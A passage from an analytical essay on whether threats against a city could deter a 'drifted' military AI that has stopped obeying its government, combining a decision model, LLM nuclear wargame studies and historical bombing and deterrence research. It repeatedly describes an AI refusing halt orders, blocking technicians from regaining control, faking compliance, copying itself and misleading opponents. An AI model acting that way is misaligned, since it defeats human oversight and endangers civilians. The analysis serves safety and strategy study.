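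In the model, the threat weakens if the rival kills a million of the city's 5 million residents, because those people are dead whatever the AI does next and their deaths no longer affect its choice. With 4 million left to threaten, *w* must exceed 8.33 instead of 6.67 for the threat to restrain the AI. An AI with *w* = 8, which was holding back before the killings, no longer has a reason to. After 3 million deaths, the threshold is 16.67.

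Killing people can still increase the pressure for a while, because it may convince the AI that the rival is serious. If the first million deaths raise *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 and leave *r* at 0.1, the threshold for *w* falls to 5, even with fewer people left to threaten. But if the deaths also raise *r* to 0.4, the threshold goes up to 12.5. The effect depends heavily on when the rival strikes. Striking after the AI advances and stopping when it stops shows that holding back protects the survivors, but striking while the AI is already holding back shows that it doesn't.

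The rival also has an interest in keeping the residents where they are. *The Diplomacy of Violence* describes how American forces shelled Vera Cruz for 48 hours during the war with Mexico. Foreign consuls then asked for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. General Scott refused because he expected their presence to help make the city surrender, and he said his troops would fire on anyone who tried to get out.

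### The rival's costs and the audience

The model describes only the AI's side of the choice, but the rival has something to lose too. Baumann gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob pays her $1,000. If she carried out the threat, Bob would lose 20 times as much as she would. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost Alice $2,500, five times as much as before, and Bob would lose $11,000, only 4.4 times her loss.

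In the opening case the AI commands the missile forces, so it can retaliate. If the rival expects it to do so for the loss of the city, the rival is less likely to strike, and *q* should be lower than for a defenceless target. But this depends on the AI's other values. An AI that retained a civilian model's concern for people everywhere might be unwilling to kill the rival's citizens in return, and the rival might know this.

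Other states will also be watching. If the AI gives in, it reveals that it cares about the city, which an observer could not have told from its earlier disobedience. The same rival could then come back with a bigger demand, and other countries could make threats of their own. Call the cost of this to the AI *C*. Holding back is now worth −*wHr* − *C*, and the threat works only if

*wH*(*q* − *r*) > *G* + *C*.

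If *C* is 5, the threshold for *w* in the original example rises from 6.67 to 10. Having several threateners may make deterrence even harder, because the AI can't keep the city safe by complying if their demands contradict each other. Baumann tentatively doubts that such "threat auctions" would work well, since they give the target a stronger reason to refuse everyone.

Several of Baumann's other factors could push either way:

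- The AI might hide its concern for the city, in which case the rival may never think of threatening it.
- It might pretend to comply, pulling back its bombers while preparing a cyberattack. If the rival can't check, the threat is worth less to it.
- It might be risk-averse, and count a 40 percent chance of losing the city as worse than the model does.
- The city might contain people the rival values, such as its own citizens, which would make the threat less believable.

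I would not expect any of these to rescue a threat against an AI that barely cares.

### Bargaining between an AI and a state

The two sides might fail to agree on a deal that avoids a strike on the city, even if the strike would be bad for both. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines why, using the bargaining model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. The paper considers AIs that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans.

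In the bargaining model, two sides dispute a pot of resources. The winner of a war takes the whole pot, but the war destroys part of it. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 of the pot, to each. Any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is therefore better for both than war. Such splits always exist if the sides agree about the odds and can trust each other to keep the deal.

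The two sides may disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from a war, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with an AI. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and AI systems may behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. Humans and AIs may also interpret the same evidence differently, and both have reasons to bluff. In the opening case, the AI could expect its bombers to get through while the rival expects its air defences to hold.

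Even if the AI and its rival agree about the odds, they may not be able to trust a deal. An AI that is likely to become more powerful can't easily promise not to use that power later, so its opponent has a reason to attack now. Some deals also shift power by themselves. In Goldstein's example, an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute. The drifted AI would similarly lose power if it held back long enough for technicians to regain control of its forces. And a rival that expects the AI to take over more of the home state's forces next month has a reason to strike this month, whatever the AI does. That raises *r*, which the rival most needs to keep low.

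Limiting a war once it starts is also difficult. In another of Goldstein's examples, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights all-out against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Human armies have often relied on conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, to know what to expect from each other. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. Goldstein warns that with AIs there may be "no AI civilians, and no AI hostages".

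Any concern the AI still has for the people of its home state would partly fill this gap, because each side would have cities it wants to keep and could spare the other's in return. But a strike on the AI may be hard to distinguish from a strike on its people. Goldstein notes that an AI's data centres may be inside cities. A rival that bombed a data centre to disable the AI could kill thousands of residents, and the AI might conclude that sparing the rival's cities had not protected its own people.

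### Can anyone deter a rogue AI?

Some analysts doubt that deterrence applies to an uncontrolled AI. Generous, Cook and Pruet argued in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a November 2025 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal penalties and even military force may lose their effect. They write that such an AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten", and later state without qualification that the promise of retaliation cannot coerce it.

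Much of this argument concerns threats against the AI itself. An AI with copies in ten countries has little to fear from the bombing of one data centre, but it can't make copies of the people in the city. If it wants those particular people to live, the rival still has something to threaten, even if the AI itself would survive an attack. The AI's remaining concern for them therefore answers this part of the argument. It also makes the balance of power less important than in Goldstein's account, which does not apply to AIs vastly stronger than humans. Even a far stronger AI could have a reason to hold back, as long as the rival's missiles could still reach the city.

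The rest of the argument still holds. A very capable AI might find a way to stop the missiles, which would lower *q*. It might mislead the rival, for example by making its bombers appear to have withdrawn. Generous and colleagues may also be right that most uncontrolled AIs would have no incentive that a threat could exploit. The model gives the same result for any AI whose *w* is zero, and for practical purposes for many whose *w* is small.

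*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. It starts with humans who can impose credible sanctions on a superintelligence, then weakens their position step by step. The bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. But that stake could be no more than a need for what people produce. A superintelligence with only that need, like the AI that valued only aircraft repairs, could do without any city whose work it could get elsewhere.

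## How AI models have responded to threats in experiments

Several teams have put language models in charge of countries in fictional crises and recorded how they behaved under pressure. In the most detailed of these studies, the models never made a concession, though the simulation's rules may explain much of this.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

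On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it meant to do and an action, which didn't have to match the signal. It picked the action from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's signal or action until the next turn. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

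Threats and nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent de-escalate. Payne counted 28 turns in which a model used nuclear weapons on the battlefield or escalated further, and the game continued. Opponents de-escalated after 4 of them, or 14 percent (the paper's main text puts the rate at 18 percent). They de-escalated somewhat more often after explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", in 77 of 285 cases, or 27 percent. Eight of the 30 options involved giving way, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

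These numbers are weaker evidence against deterrence than they appear, because Payne counts a threat as successful only if the opponent de-escalates on the following turn. That is closer to a test of compellence. If one side warns the other not to use nuclear weapons, and the other carries on with its conventional attack, the warning may well have worked, but Payne would count it as a failure. Payne also gives no rate of de-escalation for turns without a threat, so it is unclear whether 27 percent is more or less than usual.

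The scoring may matter even more. After each turn, territory shifted toward whichever side had chosen the more extreme action, and a big enough lead won the game. In one game between two copies of Claude, the copy that had been close to defeat threatened the other's cities on turn 7, while the other made a lesser nuclear threat. The first copy won immediately because the rules gave it territory for making the greater threat, not because the other copy backed down. Payne suggests that training may leave models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possibility is that the models avoided conceding because each turn's results showed that milder actions lost territory.

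The models did not reliably become cautious when they believed the other side's threats. The two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and their game ended by turn 7. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One game of each kind can't settle the question, though the contrast fits the earlier model, in which a believable threat restrains a target only if the target cares enough about what it would lose.

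The models also did poorly at assurance. Eighteen of the 21 games included an accident, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider this. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. In the opening case, a rival that moved a missile by mistake and said nothing would raise *r*, the AI's estimate of the chance of a strike even if the AI holds back.

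The sharpest change in behaviour came with deadlines. GPT-5.2 reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with deadlines. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it acknowledged that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which could have contributed to the change. Still, a rival cannot safely assume that an AI that has held back for three weeks will hold back in the hour before technicians regain control of its missiles.

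### Threats against cities

One of the 30 options was to target the enemy's major cities and demand surrender, which is very close to the threat in the opening case. Claude went that far in 64 percent of its games, though it never chose all-out nuclear war. The 28 turns in Payne's count include both threats to cities and battlefield strikes, and the paper gives no separate success rate for the threats.

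Gemini made the most explicit threat against civilians, saying it would launch at its opponent's population centres unless all operations stopped. It added, "we either win together or perish together." But it made the threat on turn 15, the last turn of the game, and signals became visible only a turn later. GPT-5.2 therefore could not have read the threat before choosing its own move, so the episode provides no evidence of whether such a threat works.

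The reasoning that Payne quotes from models under threat, in the main text and the appendices, is about territory, allies and reputation, and none of it weighs the deaths of the model's own citizens. Claude, playing a great power facing a challenger, accepted a high risk of escalation because looking weak would end "my personal legacy and the state's global dominance".

The game gave the models little reason to consider their citizens. It tracked territory and military strength but not lives, so losing a city hurt a player only through those two measures. Each model also received a profile of the leader it was playing. One leader's main concerns were credibility, avoiding war and holding an alliance together, and the other's were prestige, ideology and a personal legacy. A model could therefore ignore its own population and still follow its profile.

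The models may have considered their people in passages that Payne doesn't quote. They produced about 780,000 words of reasoning over the tournament, and Payne has put the full results online. Searching them for mentions of a model's own civilians, and checking what the model did next, would be an easy way to learn more.

GPT-5.2 came closest to showing concern for civilians, though they were the enemy's civilians. Near the end of one game, it ordered several nuclear strikes and told its forces to avoid population centres. The accident rule then turned the order into all-out nuclear war. Even without the accident, the order would be evidence of how a model prefers to attack, but not of whether it would give up an advance to save anyone.

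### Recommendations without an opponent

Models look much more restrained when they answer one question at a time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. They used a real country as the decision-maker and asked eight models what it should do. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

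The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 percent of their escalation answers. The lowest and highest rates both came from Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. In Payne's games, by contrast, roughly 40 percent of choices were at the level of nuclear signalling or above.

This gap doesn't show that either study is wrong, because the two differ in many ways. Payne's models faced an opponent that had often just escalated, under rules that rewarded escalating further, while Jensen and colleagues' models had no opponent and no score. GPT-5.2 was the only model version tested in both studies. In both, models were far readier to make threats than to start an all-out nuclear war.

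They also agree, more loosely, that desperate circumstances can make models more likely to choose force. Jensen and colleagues added text to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was in danger and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and it did not fall significantly for any model. This is discouraging for a rival trying to deter a model by telling it that its nation is in danger. However, the warning and the suggestion of a strike always appeared together, so the suggestion alone may have caused the increase.

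Models gave the same answer on all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. If a military AI were that inconsistent, a rival who tested a copy of it and saw it hold back once would learn very little about its character.

The answers also varied with the country in the question. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The models may have been working out what each country would be expected to do, which may differ from what the models would protect if the choice were their own.

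### A dispute over Greenland

Payne's models had eight options for giving way and used none of them. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) also let models concede, in a game about American attempts to acquire Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games of five rounds each. They could make offers, appeal to institutions or to values, concede, or escalate through military pressure, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric or a threat to leave the alliance.

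Some prompts presented an American takeover as a real possibility. In the English-language games, these prompts raised the share of escalatory actions from 10.7 to 28.6 percent, with increases in all eight models. On the study's index, the increase for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, was about twelve times that for Claude Opus 4.7.

It is unclear whether this supports Payne's finding that threats provoke more than they restrain, because every role received the same background and the headline percentages pool all six roles. Some of the increase may come from Denmark and Greenland resisting, which would be a response to a threat, and some from the United States pressing harder once the prompt had made a takeover seem achievable, which would not. In addition, the threat in the prompt was to Greenland's political status, with no mention of killing its residents.

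Other prompts stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, and the escalation rate in those games was 10.9 percent. Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset the effect of coercion. Their comparison doesn't quite show that, because the legal prompts replaced the coercive ones, and 10.9 percent is almost the same as the rate with neither type of prompt. A fourth set of prompts combined the two and would be a better test, but it isn't included in the headline results.

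The data also have problems. In their own check, Adl and Williams classed 317 of the 2,572 English games as the output of a mock program instead of a language model, but the number of observations they analysed shows that they left those games in. The simulator also recorded a cooperative offer when a call to a real model failed. The direction of the main result may still hold, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

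There is even less evidence on giving way to threats. Among 3,080 games with no failed calls, Adl and Williams found 58 in which the United States gained something from Denmark or Greenland without using any of the four escalatory actions against them. Forty-nine of the 58 used Danish or Chinese prompts, and their check could not confirm that a real model had played any of the games in those languages. Outside geopolitics, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that when AI agents refused a request after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80 percent of the time and said 77 percent of the time that it did not affect their decision, even where refusing put a named person at risk.

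### Varying concern and threat separately

All the models in the crisis studies were playing or advising someone else. They knew their role and may have known that no real people were in danger. None had been a loyal military system and then stopped obeying. A model that defied a threat in one of these games might have been indifferent to the people at risk, thought the opponent was bluffing, expected an attack anyway, or wanted what was at stake too much to back down. It might also have been imitating the stubborn leaders in its training data. The published results can't distinguish these explanations, which have very different implications for a rival.

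An experiment could separate some of them by varying the AI's concern for residents and the threat independently. Researchers would train two copies of one model to run the forces of a simulated country. They would reward one copy for holding territory and keeping residents alive, and the other only for holding territory. They would also train both to keep fighting when their government ordered a halt, so that both had drifted in the same way.

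Before making any threats, the researchers would check that the training had worked. They could have a flood endanger a city and see how much territory each copy gave up to evacuate it. This would let them estimate *w*, the weight on residents' lives, from the copies' behavior without coercion. It would also catch a copy that had learned to protect power stations instead of people.

Each copy would then decide whether to advance in three versions of the same crisis: with no threat, with a threat to destroy an empty weapons range, and with a threat to destroy a city. The range matters because it shows whether a copy reacts to being threatened at all, whoever would be hurt. The results might look like this, with invented numbers for how often each copy advances:

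| What the copy learned to value | No threat | Threat to an empty range | Threat to a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory and residents | 80% | 78% | 45% |
| Territory only | 80% | 79% | 75% |

Here the threat to the city reduces advances by 35 percentage points in the first copy and by 5 in the second. The 30-point difference depends on concern for the residents. With 100 independent scenarios in each cell, the margin of error on that difference would be about 17 points, so the experiment could detect an effect this large but not a small one. If both copies backed down equally often, something other than concern would explain the threat's effect. If the first copy advanced more often under the threat to the city than without it, its concern would be making the threat backfire.

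Advancing would have to bring the same gain in every version, unlike in Payne's game, where a more extreme move earned more land. The prompt should also let the copies decide how to treat threats. A test prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instead tells a model always to give in to highly effective threats.

To test assurance with the same set-up, researchers could raise the chance that the city is struck even if a copy holds back, and see whether the copy starts to advance where the earlier model predicts. In another version, advancing would save residents from an invasion, which would show whether greater concern for them can make a copy more willing to advance. A rival would badly want to know whether an actual AI changes its behaviour in these ways, because if it does, the same threat could either protect a city or lead to its destruction.

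The experiment would still have the weakness that the deaths are fictional. Researchers could add a small real stake by making a donation depend on the fate of the simulated city, much as Betley and colleagues did with their estimates of giraffe spots. The drift would also be artificial, since the researchers would have deliberately installed the concern and the disobedience shortly before the test. They could imitate drift more closely by starting with a model trained to protect people everywhere, retraining it to win wars for one country, and measuring its remaining concern before making any threats.

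## How people and governments have responded to threats against others

The crisis games used fictional cities, and the models had no real people to lose. Human conflicts provide evidence about real threats, including many against people one side thought its opponent cared about. None of these conflicts involves anything like a drifted AI. The nearest parallel is a policy of demolishing houses, but most of the research is about bombing cities.

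### Bombing civilians to move a government

The theory behind bombing cities is that if civilians suffer enough, either the government will give in to spare them or they will force it to give in. *Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) tests this theory against the 33 strategic air campaigns that states used in international disputes in the twentieth century, and studies five in detail: Germany and Japan in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, and Iraq in 1991.

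Pape compares punishment with denial, which here means wrecking the target's plan for taking or holding territory. He counts a campaign as a success only if the target concedes while it can still fight. If the attacker has to win the war first, the coercion counts as a failure, even though the attacker got what it wanted.

By this standard, punishment rarely worked, and denial did better. American bombing failed to coerce North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 but succeeded in 1972, even though the North's population had become less vulnerable. By 1972 the North was trying to conquer the South with a large conventional offensive. Such an offensive needs a steady flow of supplies, which aircraft can attack, while guerrillas need much less.

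Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, statistically analyzed all attempts at coercion by air power from 1917 to 1999. They counted 53 attempts, of which 19 (36 percent) succeeded, according to figures quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. It was less likely to succeed when the attacker demanded a change of leadership.

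Pape gives several reasons why governments hold out. A government fighting over territory has usually already decided that the territory is worth some of its people's lives, so changing its mind takes a lot of extra suffering, more than bombing seldom causes. By Pape's figures, the bombing of Japan, the most devastating campaign against civilians, killed 900,000 people out of 70 million, or about 1.3 percent. Governments can also evacuate cities, shoot down bombers and find substitutes for scarce goods.

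The people who suffer most in a war have little power to stop it. They would have to take control from a government that has soldiers, and even small armed units can break up most uprisings if they stay loyal. A government with a loyal army can therefore lose little when its cities are destroyed. The revolutions in Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918 came only after defeats at the front had turned soldiers and sailors against the war.

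Bombed civilians don't reliably blame their own leaders. Pape argues that light bombing makes them angry at the attacker, while heavy bombing leaves them too concerned with survival to think about politics. In Germany, 62 percent of people in unbombed towns said they trusted their leaders, compared with 48 percent in heavily bombed towns. The 14-point gap isn't trivial, but it didn't lead to a revolt, and Pape calls it "hardly a decisive effect".

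Horowitz and Reiter found that the type of government had no effect on whether bombing worked. If bombing failed mainly because leaders were protected, we would expect it to work better against democracies, whose leaders need votes. Citizens who feel that the state is theirs may endure more for it, as Pape argues, or their 53 cases may be too few to reveal a difference.

This evidence has a large gap, because a study of air campaigns can't include threats that worked before any bombs fell. Pape's introduction mentions one such case, in which Nazi Germany compelled Austria and Czechoslovakia to submit. Pape also studies compellence, usually in the middle of a war, and compellence is probably harder than deterrence. He cites a count by Walter Petersen in which 24 percent of compellent threats and 63 percent of deterrent threats succeeded. But the difference vanished once Petersen allowed for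 the expected costs of war, and Pape doubts that the two samples are comparable.

The finding about denial is also less useful than it sounds. Pape admits that coercion by denial overlaps with ordinary fighting, and that the best way to win concessions without a decisive victory is to show that one could achieve it. A rival that could show it was able to defeat the AI's forces decisively would have little need to threaten a city.

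An AI that still cared about the residents would remove one of the main obstacles to this kind of coercion. The residents would not have to overthrow anyone, because the AI itself would treat their deaths as a reason not to advance. Whether they blamed the rival or their own government would matter little. Punishment could therefore probably achieve more against such an AI than its poor record against governments suggests.

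The threat could still fail for other reasons. Suppose the AI was certain that the rival would kill 900,000 residents, as many as died in the bombing of Japan, if the AI advanced, and would kill none otherwise. With *G*, the gain from advancing, still at 10, the threat would work only if *w* exceeded 11.1, so the AI with *w* = 8 would advance. Evacuating the city would raise the threshold further. The AI had also moved its launchers before the rival made its threat, and may already have allowed for some risk to the city.

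The rival might start small and raise the damage step by step. Pape expects this to work even less well than full punishment, because the target tends to conclude that the attacker doesn't dare go further. Horowitz and Reiter's result on changes of leadership is also discouraging if the rival wants the AI shut down, since demanding a shutdown is the nearest equivalent to asking a government to step aside.

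Pape makes an exception for nuclear threats, which can outweigh almost any stake, but only if the target can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the AI in the opening case commanded nuclear missiles, then under Pape's theory the rival would be too frightened of retaliation to make the threat. So the exception helps the rival only if the rival has nuclear weapons and the AI either has none or has values that would stop it from using them.

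### Demolishing an attacker's family home

Nobody can punish a suicide attacker after the attack. During the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, the Israeli army tried to deter such attacks by demolishing the homes of attackers and of people it accused of helping them. For the attackers themselves, the threat could work only if they cared what happened to their relatives after their own deaths. This resembles the opening case, in which the rival may be unable to hurt the AI and threatens people the AI cares about. (Human rights groups have challenged the policy in court as the punishment of innocent people.)

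Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, compared 628 of these punitive demolitions with the home districts of 150 suicide attackers, month by month. They also had data on 1,172 houses that the army demolished in 2004 and 2005 because of where they stood, for example near the Egyptian border or overlooking a road that settlers used. The army did not accuse the residents of anything, and Benmelech and colleagues call these demolitions precautionary.

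Benmelech and colleagues tested whether a district produced fewer attackers than usual in the month after a demolition, allowing for changes in violence from year to year. They compared each district with itself because violent districts have both more attackers and more demolitions, so a comparison between districts can make demolitions seem to increase attacks.

| | Punitive | Precautionary |
|---|---|---|
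| Why the army chose the house | A resident's alleged part in an attack | Its location |
| Years of data | 2000–2005 | 2004–2005 |
| Effect of one more demolition on the number of attackers | −5.9% | +5.1% |
| One standard deviation | 2.04 houses | 7.99 houses |
| Effect of a one-standard-deviation increase | −11.7% | +48.7% |

Benmelech and colleagues emphasise the figures in the last row, which make precautionary demolitions look about four times as powerful as punitive ones. Most of that difference arises because the row shows the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of demolitions varied. That was about two houses for punitive demolitions and eight for precautionary ones. Per house demolished, the two effects are nearly equal in size and opposite in direction.

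The result for punitive demolitions is the firmer of the two. It held up when Benmelech and colleagues measured demolitions by number of residents or floor area, and when they left out demolitions that directly followed a suicide attack, when other security measures were also likely. The effect was clear after one month but then shrank almost steadily towards zero over the next few months.

The evidence on precautionary demolitions is thin. The data cover at most 28 attackers, and more than half of the houses were in Rafah. The increase was statistically significant only when Benmelech and colleagues left out Rafah and analyzed the data by district rather than by town or village.

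A follow-up study, *When Deterrence Backfires* (Freedman and Klor, 2022), gives some support to the contrast. It combined the demolition records with 25 polls of about 1,200 Palestinians each. After precautionary demolitions, support fell slightly for negotiations with Israel and for Fatah, the more moderate of the main factions. Both declines were under 2 percent for a one-standard-deviation increase in demolitions. Freedman and Klor also linked these shifts to more Israeli deaths in the following months, but they warn that the link does not prove causation.

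They report that punitive demolitions did not change opinion, but one of their estimates conflicts with this. When they included both types of demolition and used only the data from 2004 and 2005, support for negotiations fell significantly in the four weeks after punitive demolitions. The effect was not significant over eight or twelve weeks, and one significant result among several may be due to chance.

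Research on other conflicts is divided. Freedman and Klor cite two studies in which indiscriminate violence reduced later attacks, one of them on Russian attacks in Chechnya. In the 2021 interview *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?*, Klor called the evidence on Israeli demolitions and retaliation mixed.

Still, one would expect this contrast if punishment deters only when it depends on conduct. Under the punitive policy, a family could expect to keep its home if none of its members took part in an attack, but under the precautionary policy, a family near the border could lose its home whatever its members did. In the model, punitive demolitions raise *q*, the chance of harm after defiance, while precautionary ones raise *r*, the chance of harm despite restraint.

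But raising *r* can only cancel a threat, not give anyone a new reason to attack. If precautionary demolitions did produce more attackers than no demolitions, there must have been another cause, such as anger or a wish to stop the demolishers. An AI may not feel anger, but it could want to stop the rival if it expected that destroying the rival's missiles would protect the residents.

There is also some doubt about why the punitive policy worked. Udi Shani, the general who led an army committee that came out against demolitions, told The New Republic that most of the security professionals wanted to continue them because families had turned in relatives who were planning attacks. (According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the army stopped the practice in 2005 because internal studies had found it ineffective. Shani denied that there had ever been such a finding and said that moral concerns and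 public relations had influenced the committee.)

If families stopped attacks by informing on relatives, that part of the effect would not carry over to an AI, because the people of the threatened city have no comparable way to stop it. Even the technicians have failed to cut its access to the forces. The army could also influence a large number of possible recruits. A fall of 11.7 percent, or about one in nine dropping out, would be a useful result for a policy applied over years, but it is very weak evidence about whether a single AI would hold back in a single crisis.

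The army also carried out its threat hundreds of times, so everyone could see that it was serious, whereas the rival hopes never to destroy the city. But an AI would be less likely than people to forget a threat after a few months.

Benmelech and colleagues studied only suicide attacks, so they may have missed attackers who turned to other methods. They conclude that politics, more than any security measure, explains why campaigns of suicide attacks begin and end.

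### What Soviet leaders valued

To deter the Soviet Union, American officials had to judge what its leaders would least like to lose. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) show that officials at an April 1979 meeting were divided over what "really" deterred the Soviet leadership. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, said it was the threat to the Soviet population, but Harold Brown, the defense secretary, disagreed.

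The policy that followed was closer to Brown's view. On 25 July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which aimed an initial nuclear response mainly at "military and control targets". These included nuclear forces, command posts, armies on the move and the industries that supported them. Guidance from 1974 had also given priority to targeting the industries the Soviet Union would need to recover from a war, but PD-59 dropped that priority.

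The change was smaller than newspapers suggested at the time. American war plans had always given priority to military targets, and they included options for sparing cities and industry unless the Soviet Union had already attacked American cities. PD-59 also kept options for striking the political leadership and general industry, immediately or later in the war. The United States could therefore keep threatening the Soviet population without saying so. According to the archive's account of the 1979 meeting, the officials knew that international law forbade aiming at civilians directly, but they all understood that attacking industry would kill civilians.

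Only one of the two arguments for the new emphasis depended on what Soviet leaders valued. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Carter War Plan Released* (2012) describes PD-59 as an attempt to threaten the Soviet Union's ability to fight a nuclear war and keep its power. This threat makes most sense if leaders who could accept enormous civilian losses would still fear losing their army and their control of the state.

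The other argument for PD-59 came from a 1978 Pentagon review, which concluded that the Soviets believed they could win a nuclear war. If so, the United States needed to convince them that their forces would not survive to dominate the world afterwards. This is close to deterrence by denial, and it could apply even to leaders who cared deeply about their people but expected a quick victory with few losses. Support for PD-59 is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought Soviet leaders were indifferent to civilian deaths.

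Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, doubted the claim that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. He had not seen the directive, because the White House had kept the department out of its drafting. In September 1980 he warned that officials might be relying too heavily on Soviet military writings. He pointed out that American military writings could just as easily persuade Moscow that Washington believed in winning a nuclear war. Later studies supported him, finding that Soviet leaders thought neither side could win and had little confidence that their country would survive.

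Other critics thought the new targets would make war more likely. Shulman argued that threatening leaders and their communications would make the Soviets feel more vulnerable and the balance less stable. Herbert Scoville, a former official, worried that less terrible options would make nuclear weapons easier to use. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to end the war if American missiles had destroyed the Soviet command centres. In 2012, Brown answered such criticism by saying that he had never believed a limited nuclear war could be controlled, but that the president still needed options.

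No outcome can settle this dispute. The Soviet Union never attacked, but that doesn't show whether its leaders feared more for their cities or for their own power, or whether they ever meant to attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says it is unclear how they perceived the directive.

The rival in the opening case would have the same difficulty and less evidence. Brzezinski and Brown disagreed about human leaders whose country had been the main American adversary for three decades, while nobody has experience with drifted military AIs. Shulman's warning also applies, because an AI trained on military writings could recite a doctrine of victory without acting on it, or talk about protecting civilians without giving them much weight.

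The rival could hedge, as PD-59 did, by threatening both the city and the AI's forces. This could also deter an AI that valued its aircraft more than the residents. But an AI that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them first, and that reason may be strongest if it wants the missiles to protect the residents. Adding military targets to the threat could therefore provoke an attack by an AI that a threat to the city alone might have restrained.

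Stone's question may be even more serious for an AI. If American missiles had destroyed the Soviet command centres, surviving officers might still have decided for themselves to stop fighting. In the opening case, automated launchers might be programmed to fire if they lost contact with the AI, in which case destroying its data centres would set off the attack the rival was trying to prevent.

The home state may still hold a copy of the AI from before the crisis, along with its training records, and could test which losses the copy tries hardest to avoid. The copy might not have drifted in the same way as the deployed AI, and the tests would have the weaknesses of any simulated crisis. Even so, no Cold War government had this advantage, and American officials could not run such tests on the Soviet leadership.

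## What the AI could do instead of giving in

When a rival threatens the city, an AI that cares about the residents has a reason to hold back, but it also has a reason to look for another way to keep them alive. It could destroy the rival's missiles, move the residents, commit itself to never giving in, or convince the rival that it doesn't care about the residents.

### Destroying the missiles first

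To disarm the rival, the AI would have to find the missiles, hit them before the rival could fire, and shoot down any it missed. Let *C* now stand for the aircraft lost in this attack, the missiles used and any weight the AI gives to deaths in the rival's country. (Earlier, *C* stood for what the AI loses by revealing its concern.) Let *s* be the chance that the rival still destroys the city afterwards. Attacking the missiles and then advancing is worth *G* − *C* − *wHs*.

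This example uses the original numbers (*G* is 10, the city has 5 million people, *q* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.1) and sets *C* to 4.

| Option | Value if *w* = 8 | Value if *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −4 | −10 |
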